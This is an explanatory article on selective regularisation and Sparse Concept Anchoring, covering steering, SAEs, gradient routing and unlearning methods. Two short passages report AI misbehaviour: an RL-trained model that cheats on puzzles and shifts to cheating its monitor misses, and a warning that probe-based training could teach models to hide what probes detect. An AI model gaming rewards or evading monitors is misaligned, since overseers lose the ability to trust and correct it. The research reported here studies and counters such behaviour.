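# Selective regularisation for representation engineering: training a model to represent chosen concepts in chosen ways

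## What it means to regularise a network's activations

Selective regularisation is a way of training a neural network to represent a few chosen concepts at known places in its internal computations. It does this by adding terms to the quantity that training minimises. It is a form of representation engineering, a field in which researchers try to control models through their internal states instead of their inputs or outputs. Most other methods in the field search for a concept in a model that has already been trained.

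A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the resulting list of numbers to the next layer. That list is the layer's activation, or hidden state, for that input. Unlike the weights, activations change from one input to the next. A network's representation of something, such as the sentiment of a film review, is the way its activations encode it.

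Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network did. The task loss measures how badly it did at its main job. For a language model, the task loss is low when the model gave high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A regulariser is a term added to the task loss. *Regularization for Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, 2016) gives the textbook definition of regularisation as any change to a learning algorithm meant to lower its error on new data but not on the training data. The losses discussed here are also terms added to the task loss, but their purpose is to make a concept easy to find, steer or remove.

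The most familiar regularisers act on weights. For instance, adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss keeps the weights small. In *Chapter 7.10*, a set of notes on a standard textbook, Ma (2025) contrasts sparse weights, which leave a network with few connections, with sparse activations, which leave few neurons active on a given input. A network uses the same weights for every input, so a weight penalty cannot single out particular inputs, whereas an activation penalty can apply to a text about nerve agents and not to a recipe.

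A penalty on outputs can also target particular inputs, but many internal arrangements produce the same outputs. For example, reordering the units of a hidden layer, and the weights on either side to match, leaves every output unchanged. The loss needs a term computed from the activations themselves to favour one of these arrangements over another.

### The general objective

For a training example x, the loss has this form:

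$$L_{\text{total}}(x) = L_{\text{task}}(x) + \sum_k \lambda_k \, s_k(x) \, \Omega_k(h(x))$$

Here h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer. Each Ω is a penalty that is small when the activation has the desired shape, each λ is the weight on that penalty, and each s turns the penalty on (1) or off (0), usually according to a label on the example. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) uses a loss of this form, with two groups of extra terms. Structural terms apply to every example and give the whole activation space a workable shape. The paper's structural term pushes the activations in a batch apart, so it is strictly a function of pairs of examples. Concept terms control where particular concepts are represented, and those that attract activations apply only to labelled examples. In the paper's experiments, more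 than 99.9 per cent of training samples had no label for a given concept.

When a switch is 0, its term adds nothing to the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight. When the switch is 1, the term's gradient flows backwards from h(x) into the layers that produced it. The layers after h(x) get no gradient from the term, so only the task loss trains them to read the concept from its current location or to work without it. A low penalty therefore shows that the concept is represented in the intended place, but not whether the rest of the network relies on it there.

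"Selective" has several senses in this literature. Regularisation can be selective about examples, applying only to colours labelled red, for instance, or to texts labelled hazardous. In models that process sequences, it can also be selective about token positions. A language model computes a separate activation at each layer for each token, so *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) indexes activations by layer, model component and token position. A label on a 500-token passage does not specify which positions the loss should apply to. Fraser and Wielopolski suggest starting with weak regularisation on all of them, but have not yet tried it.

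In the remaining sense, a penalty is selective about which parts of an activation vector it acts on. It can act only on a few coordinates, on the part of the vector lying along one direction, or on features that a separate tool has extracted from the vector. Fraser and Wielopolski use one term that is selective in this sense but applies to every example, labelled or not, pushing it away from a reserved coordinate. Their anchor term applies only to rare labelled examples, but it pulls the whole vector towards one point.

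### Concepts as directions

Every such penalty needs a target, usually a direction in activation space. This is because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. That wording, which most researchers now cite, dates from 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's rise to a 2013 finding that, among vectors that stand for words, the step from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". Where the hypothesis holds for a concept, the dot product of an activation with the concept's direction measures how much of the concept is present. Adding the direction to the activation strengthens the concept, and subtracting it weakens the concept.

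The hypothesis has a strong version, in which all features are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. Counterexamples have largely refuted the strong version. The best known come from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, in which Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that need more than one dimension. They found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. A line could not represent these cycles, because it would put Sunday and Monday far apart, at opposite ends. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the results suggested that the models use them to add days to days and months to months.

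Engels and colleagues call a feature truly multi-dimensional if no rotation splits it into simpler pieces, either two that vary independently or two that never occur together. In their example, latitude and longitude don't qualify because they can be split into two independent numbers. The circle of weekdays can't be split, but it lies in a flat two-dimensional plane, so they still call it linear in that wider sense. Features like this are why methods that place concepts in advance often allow a subspace of several dimensions instead of a single direction.

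Lee and colleagues also list less tidy exceptions: numbers arranged in spirals in models doing two-digit addition, token positions stored in onion-like layers in an older type of network, and relations such as company to chief executive, for which researchers found no linear map, although they found one for country to capital. How the concept is described can matter as much as the model. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes (simple linear models that read a property off activations) distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but probes for "my" pieces and "yours" reached 99 per cent. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity means little unless it specifies the model, the layer, the feature and the data. It should also specify whether the network uses the representation or merely forms it.

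*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong claim is almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, but that directions approximate some human-interpretable features well over a useful range. Directions are therefore worth trying, but they may not work for any given concept.

The second half of the hypothesis is that an activation is a sum of a few active features from a very large set. The set can contain far more features than the activation has dimensions, which is called superposition. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that, if few enough features are active at once, a single layer can hold a number of them exponential in its number of neurons and still leave them easy for later layers to read. The feature directions then overlap, so the best direction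 for a probe to read "cat" may differ from the direction along which a layer writes it, because the probe has to avoid picking up "happy" and other features with nearby directions. Reserving a dimension for one concept conflicts with superposition, and nobody has measured how much this would harm a large model.

Selective regularisation depends less on the hypothesis than searching a finished model for a direction does. The search works only if training happened to produce such a direction, whereas adding a loss requires only that the network can still do its task with the concept placed in a chosen direction. In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser (2026) acknowledges that not all concepts are linear and proposes reserving more dimensions than a concept seems to need, so that training can determine its shape within them. Fraser describes this idea as still speculative.

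### Where the idea came from

Researchers penalised hidden activations well before anyone proposed doing so for AI safety. In *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to compare faces of people absent from its training data. The task loss alone separated people in the training data but left photographs of the same person widely scattered in activation space. So they gave each person a centre, updated it with each batch, and added to the loss the squared distance from each photograph's activation to that person's centre, multiplied by a small weight. On a standard benchmark of web photographs, accuracy at judging whether two pictures showed the same person rose from 97.37 to 99.28 per cent, removing nearly three quarters of the errors.

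This "center loss" also shows why the task loss is needed. Wen and colleagues point out that under center loss alone, the activations and centres would all shrink to zero, where the penalty is tiny but the faces are indistinguishable. Center loss is not selective in any of the senses above, and training determines where its centres end up. *Anchor-based Nearest Class Mean Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) came closer to placing concepts in advance by pulling each class towards an anchor that isn't updated with each batch.

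A second line of work uses variational autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. The variational kind encodes each input as a probability distribution, so the model can generate new images or melodies by sampling. *GLSR-VAE* (2017) added a regulariser that gave attributes of the data fixed directions in the compressed space, but it required differentiable attributes and careful tuning. Pati and Lerch (2020), in *Attribute-based Regularization of Latent Spaces for Variational Auto-Encoders*, removed the first requirement with a loss that depends only on order. If one handwritten digit is thicker than another, its value on the chosen coordinate should be higher. After training, increasing that coordinate thickens the digit. The same method worked on melodies, with attributes such as the number of notes in a bar, and *Attri-VAE*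 (2022) applied it to medical images. The loss applies only to chosen coordinates, but it compares all the examples in each batch, so every example needs a value for the attribute.

Representation engineering got its name from work on large language models. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) divided the field into reading representations and controlling them, and warned that a method good at reading may fail at control. They studied traits such as honesty and power-seeking. Wehner and colleagues describe a typical procedure. Researchers give a model prompts that tell it to be honest and prompts that tell it to lie, record its activations on both, and take the difference as a direction for honesty. They can then train a small set of added weights so that the model's activations line up more closely with that direction. This makes the activations a training target,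 but only after researchers have found the direction.

Sandy Fraser, an independent researcher in Melbourne, reversed the order in a series of posts in 2025 by fixing the direction first and then training the model. *Selective regularization for alignment-focused representation engineering* (Fraser, 2025) was partly motivated by an experiment in which models fine-tuned only to write insecure code also misbehaved in unrelated settings. If related bad behaviours lie close together inside a model, their location is worth controlling. Fraser's experiment log, *DevInterp experiments with color embeddings*, describes how Fraser first trained networks without selective labels, in successive phases that began with a few pure colours and added the rest later. Fraser replaced this with a single phase that used all the data and rare, noisy labels, partly because the separate phases would be hard to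 reproduce with text from the internet. Results also became more consistent across training runs. Fraser acknowledges that most of the techniques were not new. The new questions were how little labelling would be enough and what would happen to the unlabelled concepts around the anchored one.

### The colour autoencoder

Fraser's test network takes a colour as three numbers between 0 and 1, for its red, green and blue components (RGB), and has to return the same three numbers after passing them through a bottleneck. In the first version Fraser and Wielopolski describe, an encoder with one hidden layer of 16 units produces four numbers, a normalising step rescales them to a vector of length 1, and a decoder of the same size as the encoder turns the vector back into a colour. A second version has a five-number bottleneck and two hidden layers of 10 units in both the encoder and the decoder.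 The task loss is the squared difference between the input and output colours. Each of the 1,500 training steps uses 64 colours drawn from a grid of 512, which covers the RGB cube at eight levels per component.

The bottleneck has four numbers, although each colour has only three, because its vectors are normalised to length 1. Fixing a vector's length removes one degree of freedom. In three dimensions, vectors of length 1 form the surface of an ordinary sphere, which is two-dimensional and can't hold a solid cube of colours without loss. In four dimensions, the corresponding surface is three-dimensional, so the colours fit.

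If this network's whole bottleneck space is rotated, and the weights that write to it and read from it are rotated to match, every reconstruction stays the same, and so does the task loss. The term that pushes activations apart also stays the same, because it depends only on the angles between them. Neither term, then, determines whether red ends up along the first axis, the third, or somewhere between. The anchor term does, by pulling the few examples labelled "red" towards the point (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other colours end up arranged around it.

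Red stands in for a concept that a developer might want to suppress or delete, such as knowledge of how to make a weapon. Some runs also regularise a second concept, "vibrant", which covers all strong, bright colours, to pull them into the plane of the first two dimensions. Hue is cyclic, and the colours form a recognisable colour wheel in that plane, although no term in the loss specifies a circle.

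Colour suits a first test because the right answer is known beforehand. A researcher can compute how close orange is to red, then predict roughly how much an intervention on red should damage orange, and that it should leave blue intact. Simple colours also combine into compound ones, roughly as abstract concepts build on one another. The researcher can also show four dimensions in a few two-dimensional plots, draw each point in the colour it represents, and see at once when something has gone wrong.

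The same properties limit what a successful experiment can show. Colours already have a geometry, so the network only has to bend a cube onto a sphere. Fraser (2025) acknowledges that the colour wheel may have appeared so easily for this reason, and that concepts in language probably occupy a messier space with many more dimensions. "Red" can be computed from three input numbers with a simple formula, whereas people disagree about whether a given paragraph is deceptive. The grid also covers the whole range of possible inputs, so a new colour always falls between ones the network has already seen.

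The colour model also differs from a transformer in two ways. First, all the decoder's information about a colour passes through the bottleneck, so none of it can bypass the regularised layer. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each layer, and attention can fetch information from other tokens. Second, colours have only three degrees of freedom, which fit easily into four or five dimensions. A language model represents far more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, and the colour experiments don't show whether an anchored concept would still have its part of the space to itself in such a layer.

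## Deciding whether to shape the model in training or search it afterwards

To anchor a concept, a developer has to choose it before knowing how the finished model will behave. Developers can instead train the model normally and look for the concept later. Linear probes can then detect it, and researchers can steer the model by adding the concept's direction (a steering vector) to its activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands, and some of those features match concepts that people recognise.

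Searching has practical advantages. According to Wehner and colleagues, steering needs few examples, adds almost no computation when the model runs, and can be switched on or off for each request. An SAE doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. Researchers can also repeat a failed search, whereas a badly chosen anchor may mean retraining the model.

The main argument against searching is that it may be incomplete. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Fraser argues that a model may hold several copies of a concept in different directions. Suppressing the copies that a search finds may leave the others working, and there is no way to prove that a search found them all. For example, in one of Fraser's 2026 experiments, a small transformer learned to mix colours written either as names or as codes such as "#f00". It represented the two kinds separately, even in a version that could mix a named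 colour with a coded one. A direction for red derived only from the names could therefore miss the red in the codes.

An anchor doesn't automatically solve this problem, because the network could still keep a second copy of the concept elsewhere. Fraser has anchored red in a small transformer but, as of the latest update, had not tested whether suppressing red there stops the model from using it.

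### How reliable steering is

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 behaviours on two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. Their steering vector was the average difference in activations between the two answers, and they added multiples of it to the model's activations on new questions. If steering works, a larger multiple should increase the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour.

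The effect of steering varied widely between questions. For several behaviours, it shifted the model away from the target answer on nearly half the questions. Some of the variation came from the format. For example, some vectors worked better when the target answer was option B than when it was option A, although the researchers had shuffled the options to prevent this. The vectors also carried over only partly to prompts with different instructions. They carried over best when the model already behaved similarly under both prompts, which is a drawback because people usually want steering for behaviour that a model doesn't already show.

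Later work lets researchers predict some of these failures before they rely on a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that a vector is more reliable when the individual activation differences point in roughly the same direction as their average, and when the activations with and without the behaviour form well-separated clusters.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

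*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with simpler ways of controlling a model. It has 500 concepts, with 144 training texts for each, and uses two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept into its answer. Another language model scored each answer's use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, each from 0 to 2. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes it zero.

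In the detection test, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't. The score is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning through small learned edits to activations) | not tested | 0.741 |
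| LoRA (fine-tuning through a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The probe was among the best methods at detection but among the worst at steering, a mismatch Zou and colleagues had warned about. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, did much better than the other single directions because its direction was also trained to produce the right text. Prompting gained most from the larger model, with its score rising from about 0.7 to 1.07.

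Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that the SAE result was partly due to poor labels. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a steering strength for each feature. SAEs then came close to LoRA on the benchmark but stayed behind prompting. However, Jørgensen and Hansen first filtered for features likely to influence the output and then kept only the best-matched ones, so their result doesn't show that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept that a developer has already chosen.

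Two other papers agree with these results. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test on the larger Gemma model and got 1.079, almost exactly the original score. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tested a small trained component called a shift adapter on all 500 concepts, using the smaller model. The adapter scored 0.867, compared with 0.914 for LoRA. This test used shorter answers and different instructions, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

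Wehner and colleagues' survey found the opposite, that representation engineering tends to control models better than prompting or fine-tuning. But the survey collected comparisons from many separate papers, whereas Wu and colleagues ran every method on the same tasks, so their benchmark is better evidence for the tasks it covers.

Those tasks involve adding a concept to a model's answers. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage here, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But a developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge can't rely on a prompt, because it leaves the knowledge in the weights, where a user who gets round the prompt can still reach it.

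### Reserving a place for a concept

Concept bottleneck models, which date from 2020, build concepts into the architecture. The network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, then computes its answer from those predictions alone. A bird classifier might predict wing colour and beak shape before naming the species. If it gets the beak shape wrong, a person can correct that value and see whether the answer changes.

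This gives direct control, but the standard version needs a label for every concept on every training example, and the concepts must cover everything the task requires. That is feasible for bird species but not for general text, because nobody could list everything that helps a model predict the next word. Selective regularisation avoids this problem because it needs only a few chosen concepts.

Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, reserved a place for a concept without retraining the language model at all. They attached an SAE to one layer of Llama 3 8B and trained only the SAE. It had 24,576 features, and they assigned the first, h₀, to a chosen concept such as toxicity. The loss for each token was:

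$$L = \frac{\lVert \bar{x} - x \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2} + \text{CE}\big(\text{sigmoid}(h_0),\, y\big)$$

Here x is the layer's original output and x̄ is the SAE's reconstruction of it. The second term is the cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, between the reserved feature and the label y. Every token gets the label of the whole text. Härle and colleagues expected that words unrelated to toxicity would appear in both toxic and harmless texts, so their labels would average out.

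When the model runs, a user can multiply h₀ by a chosen factor before the SAE's reconstruction replaces the layer's output. Strongly negative factors cut the toxicity of the model's continuations by about 15 per cent on average, and by up to 30 per cent after the most toxic prompts. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. The reserved feature also concentrated the information well. A decision tree that classified texts from this SAE's features needed up to 98 per cent fewer nodes than one using an ordinary SAE's features to reach the same accuracy.

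SCAR guarantees a feature for the chosen concept, which an ordinary SAE does not. But it leaves the language model unchanged, so any copies of the concept in other layers remain. The method suits someone who wants an adjustable control, but not someone who has to show that a capability is gone.

### Masking gradients instead of adding a loss

Gradient routing reserves a place in the model's weights. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed it as a way to control which parts of a network learn from which data. Fraser, who missed the method when first reviewing the literature, now calls it a neighbour of Sparse Concept Anchoring (SCA). The difference shows up in a single training step on a text labelled "virology":

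1. The network processes the text and training computes the task loss. SCA also computes a penalty from the activations at the chosen layer. Gradient routing does not.
2. The gradients flow backwards. With SCA, all the weights receive the gradient of the task loss, and the layers before the chosen activation also receive the gradient of the penalty. With gradient routing, a mask blocks the task gradient for ordinary weights and lets it through to a reserved group.
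3. The weights change. With SCA, they change so that the activation moves towards the anchor. With gradient routing, only the reserved weights learn from the text.

In symbols, the gradients used to update the weights θ are:

$$g_{\text{loss}} = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, s(x)\, \nabla_\theta \Omega(h(x)) \qquad\qquad g_{\text{mask}} = m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{task}}$$

The mask m(x) holds one number for each weight, usually 0 or 1, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Suppose the task gradient is 0.4 for an ordinary weight and 0.3 for a reserved one. Masking turns these into 0 and 0.3. An added loss keeps both gradients and adds its own, which may be positive or negative.

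Cloud and colleagues apply the mask to activations during the backward pass. They replace an activation a with m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a), where "stop" keeps the value but blocks its gradient. The two parts always add up to a, so the mask affects how the network learns without changing the output it computes.

A mask therefore controls only which weights learn about virology, while an anchor controls only the direction that represents it. Knowing the direction lets users predict the damage from an intervention, as with red in the colour autoencoder. With gradient routing, they have to delete the reserved weights and measure what happens.

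### What gradient routing has achieved

Cloud and colleagues argue that when labels are incomplete, routing works better than leaving the labelled virology texts out of training, because of an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled texts builds useful features in the reserved weights. Those features then help to predict similar unlabelled texts, which leaves less error for the ordinary weights to learn from.

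In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer with 303 million parameters and routed the gradients for the single token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not routed the gradients for those tokens. Adding a number to this dimension made the model write about California.

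A test on a model with 0.7 billion parameters was closer to a safety application, and its result was more modest. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology into 80 units in each of eight layers, then deleted those units. The loss rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by even more, 1.94, on ordinary web text. They repaired the model with a little training on web text, then tried to restore the lost knowledge by retraining on two hazardous examples. The loss on hazardous text was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text, so the removal was selective only after the repair. Cloud and colleagues also warn that results depend heavily on the choice of data, region and mask.

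Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a successor called selective gradient masking. It masks the gradients of the weights directly, which blocks some routes by which the earlier version let ordinary weights learn from labelled text. It treats three kinds of training text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the target domain updates only the reserved weights.
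- Text known to be ordinary passes through the network with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Text with no reliable label trains the whole network in the usual way.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, reserving one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology, and then removed biology from the model. When they fine-tuned it on biology, it took 350 steps to match a model with nothing removed. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also took 350 steps. RMU, which retrains a finished model to disrupt its activations on chosen texts, delayed relearning by only 50 steps.

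Their clearest evidence for absorption came from training a smaller model on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label, the model retained only as much Spanish after deletion as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive domain, such as virology or cybersecurity, so one training run produces several versions of a model. They measured how much a model still knew after removal by the fraction of ordinary training needed to reach the same loss. When only half the data had labels, the fraction for removed domains was 0.60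 with GRAM and 0.85 with data filtering. With complete labels, the two methods were about equal.

The mask also differs from a penalty in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or by cheating. An automatic monitor caught only some kinds of cheating. When the researchers penalised what it caught, the model switched to another kind and cheated on about 26 per cent of attempts. Their method, GRAFT, left the reward unchanged and routed learning from the flagged attempts into a removable add-on. After they deleted the add-on, the model almost never cheated and solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

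### Does the model have to be shaped early?

Fraser's case for acting during training also rests on timing. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* states that networks lose flexibility early in training, and cites a 2019 paper on critical learning periods by Achille, Rovere and Soatto, who trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurred phase lasted too long, the networks' accuracy never fully recovered.

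This supports the idea that early training can have lasting effects. But it concerns small image networks and poor input, and doesn't show that an anchor added late to a language model would fail.

The experiments by Roland and colleagues are more relevant. Besides GRAM, they tested LoRA adapters trained on the sensitive domains after the main model was finished. With complete labels, these adapters did about as well as modules trained from the beginning, at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

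Roland and colleagues' main model had never seen the sensitive texts, so it first learned each domain inside an adapter. They also tried to remove the domains from a model that had already learned them, but fine-tuning on about half a million tokens undid most of that removal. Whether the reserved place exists before the model learns the concept seems to matter more than how early it exists. Ward and colleagues' results fit this account. Their starting model cheated on fewer than 5 per cent of attempts, so most of the cheating would have come from the training they were routing.

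A developer may be able to add specialised knowledge later, in a separate stage. A broad concept such as deception is harder to postpone, because it appears throughout ordinary text and the model probably starts to learn it early. Researchers could test directly whether timing matters for SCA by introducing the same anchor at different points in a training run. Fraser plans a related test, adding anchors to an existing open-weights model, after experiments on small language models.

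### Cost and disruption

Fraser has heard two practical objections to SCA, that it sounds like it needs a lot of compute and that leading developers have tuned their training too carefully to accept new techniques. Fraser replies to the first that the extra terms add little computation to each step but may make training longer. The colour autoencoder needed 96,064 samples, a lot for such a simple task. Fraser expects the overhead to be modest in larger models, where the anchored concepts would be a much smaller part of what the model learns.

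The transformer experiments offer some support. Anchoring red barely changed the model's accuracy at mixing colours, and Fraser found that half the training passes over the data were unnecessary. For real text, the best figures come from gradient masking. Shilov and colleagues estimate their method needs 5 to 6 per cent more compute to reach the same general performance. GRAM needs no more training compute than an ordinary model, but adds up to 10 per cent to the active parameters in the feed-forward layers. This overhead could be acceptable for a serious hazard, but not for every trait a developer might like to adjust.

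In response to the concern about disruption, Fraser says that SCA adds terms to the existing loss without replacing any. This is an advantage over GRAM, which needs extra modules and a separate optimiser for each, and Roland and colleagues concede that developers may not want that complexity. But SCA has so far also relied on rescaling activations. The colour autoencoder rescales them to length 1, and Fraser's transformer follows the nGPT design, which does something similar. Most language models don't, and it is unknown whether SCA works as well without this step. Fraser also accepts that the added terms bring more settings to tune.

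Interest in this kind of training grew during 2026. The interpretability company Goodfire made it part of its research agenda under the name "intentional design". Its article *intentional design* compares current training to an extremely expensive lottery ticket, because developers can't predict in detail what they will get. *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with two Goodfire researchers, covers an early method that uses probes and reinforcement learning to reduce false statements, and describes the broader aim as controlling what models learn and how they generalise. A forum post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, warns that such training could teach models to hide what the probes look for.

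Jesse Hoogland, who runs the research organisation Timaeus and previously employed Fraser, recommended funding SCA. In a comment on Manifund, Hoogland argues that harmful structure may be hard to remove once a model has learned it, so prevention deserves more research. Hoogland worries that Fraser might move to small language models too late, and advises starting there with something simpler than deception.

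The following table gives a starting point for common goals.

| Goal | Access to training | Labels available | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a model discuss a topic or adopt a style | None | A description of the concept | A prompt, then fine-tuning if that fails |
| Detect a known concept | None, but activations must be readable | Around 150 labelled texts | Difference between average activations, or a linear probe |
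| Explore which concepts a model represents | None, but activations must be readable | None | SAE |
| Adjust a trait while the model runs | None, but activations must be editable | A labelled set of texts | ReFT-r1 or SCAR; a steering vector if it works on individual inputs |
| Remove knowledge from a finished model | Fine-tuning | Texts to forget and texts to keep | An activation loss such as RMU, if fast relearning is acceptable |
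| Stop fine-tuning from teaching a bad behaviour | Fine-tuning | A monitor that misses some cases | GRAFT |
| Keep a domain of knowledge out of a model | Full | Complete | Data filtering, or GRAM for several versions of the model |
| Keep a domain of knowledge out of a model | Full | Incomplete or noisy | Selective gradient masking or GRAM |
| Fix a concept's direction in advance | Full | Rare and noisy | SCA, so far only in toy models |

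## Choosing the target shape and writing the loss terms

SCA changes the network in one way, by rescaling every activation to length 1, and adds up to five terms to the loss. One term spreads activations out, two pull labelled examples to chosen places, and two keep activations away from places the developer wants to reserve. Fraser and Wielopolski define each term separately, so a developer can use only the ones needed for a given concept.

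### Rescaling to length 1

If h is the activation that the encoder produces, the decoder receives

$$z = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. For example, h = (3, 4, 0, 0) has length 5, so z = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The rescaled activations all lie on the surface of a sphere, and the dot product of any two is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

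Rescaling stops the network from lowering a loss just by shrinking its activations, which was the danger with center loss. It prevents only collapse to zero, though Fraser and Wielopolski say simply that it prevents collapse. All the activations could still cluster in one small region of the sphere, so SCA also has a separation term.

Rescaling also limits what the other terms can do. Changing the length of h leaves z the same, so a loss computed from z has no gradient along h and can change only the direction of h. The drawback is that later layers don't receive the length of h, so the network has to encode everything in the direction.

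Fraser's first networks used a penalty of (‖h‖ − 1)², which encouraged activations to have length 1 but didn't enforce it. *Experiment 2.4*, one of Fraser's published notebooks, explicitly rescales the activations before computing the other terms, but keeps the penalty on the encoder's output. The paper's loss omits the penalty.

### Separation

The separation term compares every pair of activations in a batch of B examples:

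$$\Omega_{\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} (z_i \cdot z_j)^{100}$$

Because the exponent is large, only the closest pairs add much to the term. A pair 60 degrees apart (cosine 0.5) adds practically nothing, a pair 18 degrees apart (cosine 0.95) adds about 0.006, and a pair 8 degrees apart (cosine 0.99) adds about 0.37. If the 512 training colours were spread evenly over the sphere in four dimensions, neighbours would be a little under 20 degrees apart. The term therefore pushes crowded colours apart and has almost no effect once they have spread out. Fraser's earlier version used an exponent of 10, which affects pairs much further apart, since a pair 18 degrees apart still adds 0.6.

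Because 100 is even, the printed formula penalises opposite activations as heavily as identical ones. The code in *Experiment 2.4.1* also sets an option called "shift", which the formula doesn't include, so the code's values may differ from those above. The loss can't reach zero because training draws colours with replacement. About one pair in 512 consists of the same colour twice, and these pairs alone add about 0.002 to the average loss.

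Comparing all pairs takes little compute in a small model. A batch of 64 colours has 2,016 pairs, but a batch of a million tokens would have about 500 billion, so the loss for a language model could use only a sample of them. *Keep Your Distance* (2025) surveys other losses that spread points over a sphere. It also proposes new ones, including an adaptation of Lloyd's algorithm, the procedure behind k-means clustering, and "sliced" losses that use the sphere's geometry directly.

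A larger model may not need the term. Fraser's anchored transformer omits it. Its activations have 64 dimensions, and in a space of that size two random directions are usually nearly perpendicular.

### Attracting labelled examples

The anchor term pulls labelled examples of a concept towards a fixed unit vector v:

$$\Omega_{\text{anchor}} = 1 - z \cdot v$$

The loss is 0 when the activation z points in the same direction as the anchor v, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. The size of its gradient is proportional to the sine of the angle between z and v, so it is largest at 90 degrees and shrinks as z approaches v. Any unit vector would work as v. Fraser and Wielopolski use a coordinate axis, which lets them delete the concept later by zeroing the weights for one coordinate.

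The anchor loss reaches zero only if every labelled example has the same activation. This is a stricter condition than the linear representation hypothesis, in which a concept is one part of an activation among many. If an activation of length 1 has a cosine of 0.9 with the anchor, the part left for everything else has length 0.44, and at a cosine of 1 nothing is left. That is harmless for pure red, which needs no further description, but a word in a passage labelled "deceptive" also has a meaning and a grammatical role, and later layers need both. For text, the anchor term would have to be weak enough that the task loss keeps it well above zero.

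The subspace term is for concepts that need more than one dimension. If D is the set of coordinates set aside for the concept, the loss is the sum of the squares of all the other coordinates:

$$\Omega_{\text{subspace}} = \sum_{i \notin D} z_i^2$$

With D = {1, 2}, this loss is zero everywhere on a circle in the first two dimensions. A one-dimensional subspace differs from an anchor because the loss is zero at both (1, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0), so labelled examples could end up at opposite ends of the axis.

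### Keeping other activations out

An anchor moves red onto the first axis, but it doesn't stop the network from using that axis for other colours. In the colour autoencoder, cyan settled at the other end of it, so deleting the axis damaged cyan as well as red. To prevent this, Fraser and Wielopolski reverse the two attracting terms:

$$\Omega_{\text{anti-anchor}} = \max(0,\; z \cdot v) \qquad\qquad \Omega_{\text{anti-subspace}} = \sum_{i \in D} z_i^2$$

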